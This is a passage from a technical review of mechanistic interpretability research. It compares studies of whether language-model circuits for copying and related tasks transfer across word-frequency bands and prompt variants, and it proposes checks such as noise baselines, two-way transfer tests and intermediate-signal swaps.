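The supposedly specialised edges helped almost equally everywhere. Adding the same number of random edges gained at most 3 points. Only about 1% of the specialised edges were stable, appearing in all three circuits for their condition.

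How much the circuits share depends on the definition of the core. The edges found in all five conditions retained 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Edges found in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% of the missing accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters. We would expect this if the larger models have more interchangeable routes, because requiring an edge to appear in every condition would then remove parts the computation needs.

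Another experiment tested whether copying the residual stream at the last token from one prompt's run into another's made the model predict the first prompt's target. In models with at least 160 million parameters, it did so at least 94% of the time, and copying worked as well between prompts from different bands as between prompts from the same band.

They conclude that the bands' representations are interchangeable, but the reported figures come from the layer where the swap worked best. This was the last layer in three of the five models and a late one in the other two, and by that point the state at the last token largely determines the output. A swap there would succeed even if the model had found the two targets in different ways, as long as it wrote its answers in the same format. The transfer results are therefore better evidence for a shared mechanism than the swaps are.

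A control experiment shows that the transfer test can detect different mechanisms. It used small transformers trained on a task in which the first token determines whether the model should copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. In six models, ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and the memorised answers on MLP blocks. Circuits for the two rules had an average similarity of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated circuits for the same rule. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

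A smaller replication on subject–verb agreement also found broad transfer between bands. In that task, circuits from different bands were about as similar as repeated circuits from the same band.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies agree on copying, the one task they have in common. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, that task is sequence completion, and circuits transferred in both directions for all nine pairs of variants. The failures came from other tasks, where the variants differ in more than word choice. A model may need extra steps to track eight boxes or a third person, but the rule for copying is the same for rare and common words.

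The tests also use different metrics, logit difference in the variant study and mainly accuracy in the copying study. Suppose a full model favours the right answer by 4 logits, a transferred circuit favours it by 1, and the altered prompt gives a logit difference of zero. The circuit's faithfulness is then only 0.25, but it may still give the right answer.

Whole circuits did not always transfer well in the copying study either. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two bands of rarer words were 92% accurate on the two bands of more common words, but circuits from the more common bands were only 72% accurate on the rarer ones. Some of these pairs might count as one-way transfers under the variant study's rule. The researchers attribute the asymmetry to circuit size, since circuits for rarer words had more edges and included most of the edges in circuits for more common words.

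The variant study avoids this problem by fixing every circuit at 5% of the edges, but if one variant needs more edges than another, its circuit may leave out something necessary. The experiment with mixed tasks shows that 5% is enough to hold two mechanisms, so successful transfer doesn't prove that two sets of prompts use the same mechanism.

Neither study separates token positions or the directions that signals take. The finding of a single copying mechanism applies to edges between whole components, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* explicitly leaves open whether frequency bands differ in finer ways.

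### Checks for a claim of different strategies

**A noise baseline.** Researchers should repeat the whole extraction on fresh prompts from each group and show that graphs differ more between groups than within them. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* tentatively suggests calling a circuit stable only if its average similarity across at least 100 resamples exceeds 0.8. None of the five Pythia models reached 0.8, even for circuits from the same band. In the variant study, circuits from two halves of the same data had a similarity of only 0.58. Comparing groups against repeated runs is more useful than applying a fixed threshold, because it shows whether the difference between groups exceeds the usual variation between runs.

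ACC++ always gives the same graph for the same prompt and settings, so a suitable baseline for its graphs is a set of prompts that differ only in their names. This baseline would also help show how large the effect of name order is in GPT-2.

Transfer should be tested in both directions. If the two groups use different computations, each group's circuit should do worse on the other group than that group's own circuit does, and the gap should be larger than the variation between repeated extractions. The test must keep only the edges in the circuit, whereas many studies keep every outgoing edge of any component in it. In the copying study, this more lenient rule raised the accuracy of the edges common to all five conditions by 22 to 85 percentage points, which could easily hide a failure to transfer.

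A circuit for an unrelated task is a useful control. In Llama, a circuit for entity binding scored 0.50 on the indirect object task, so partial transfer between two groups does not necessarily mean that they share anything specific to their task.

To test whether two groups use the same computation, researchers should swap the internal signal that they think differs, at a point before the model has computed the answer. If both groups use the same intermediate variable, a signal from one should have the predicted effect in the other. If they use different mechanisms, the swap between groups should fail, while the same swap within each group succeeds.

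The change from names to letters in GPT-2 comes closest to passing these checks. With both methods, neither circuit transferred to the other kind of prompt, and their similarity of 0.30 was well below the 0.58 for two halves of the same data. But the study did not measure how much the transfer scores vary when the circuits are found again, or swap an intermediate signal between the two kinds of prompt. For the ABBA and BABA prompts, the transfer test succeeded in one direction, so the case for two separate strategies depends mainly on the result of exchanging the signals at head (9,9).
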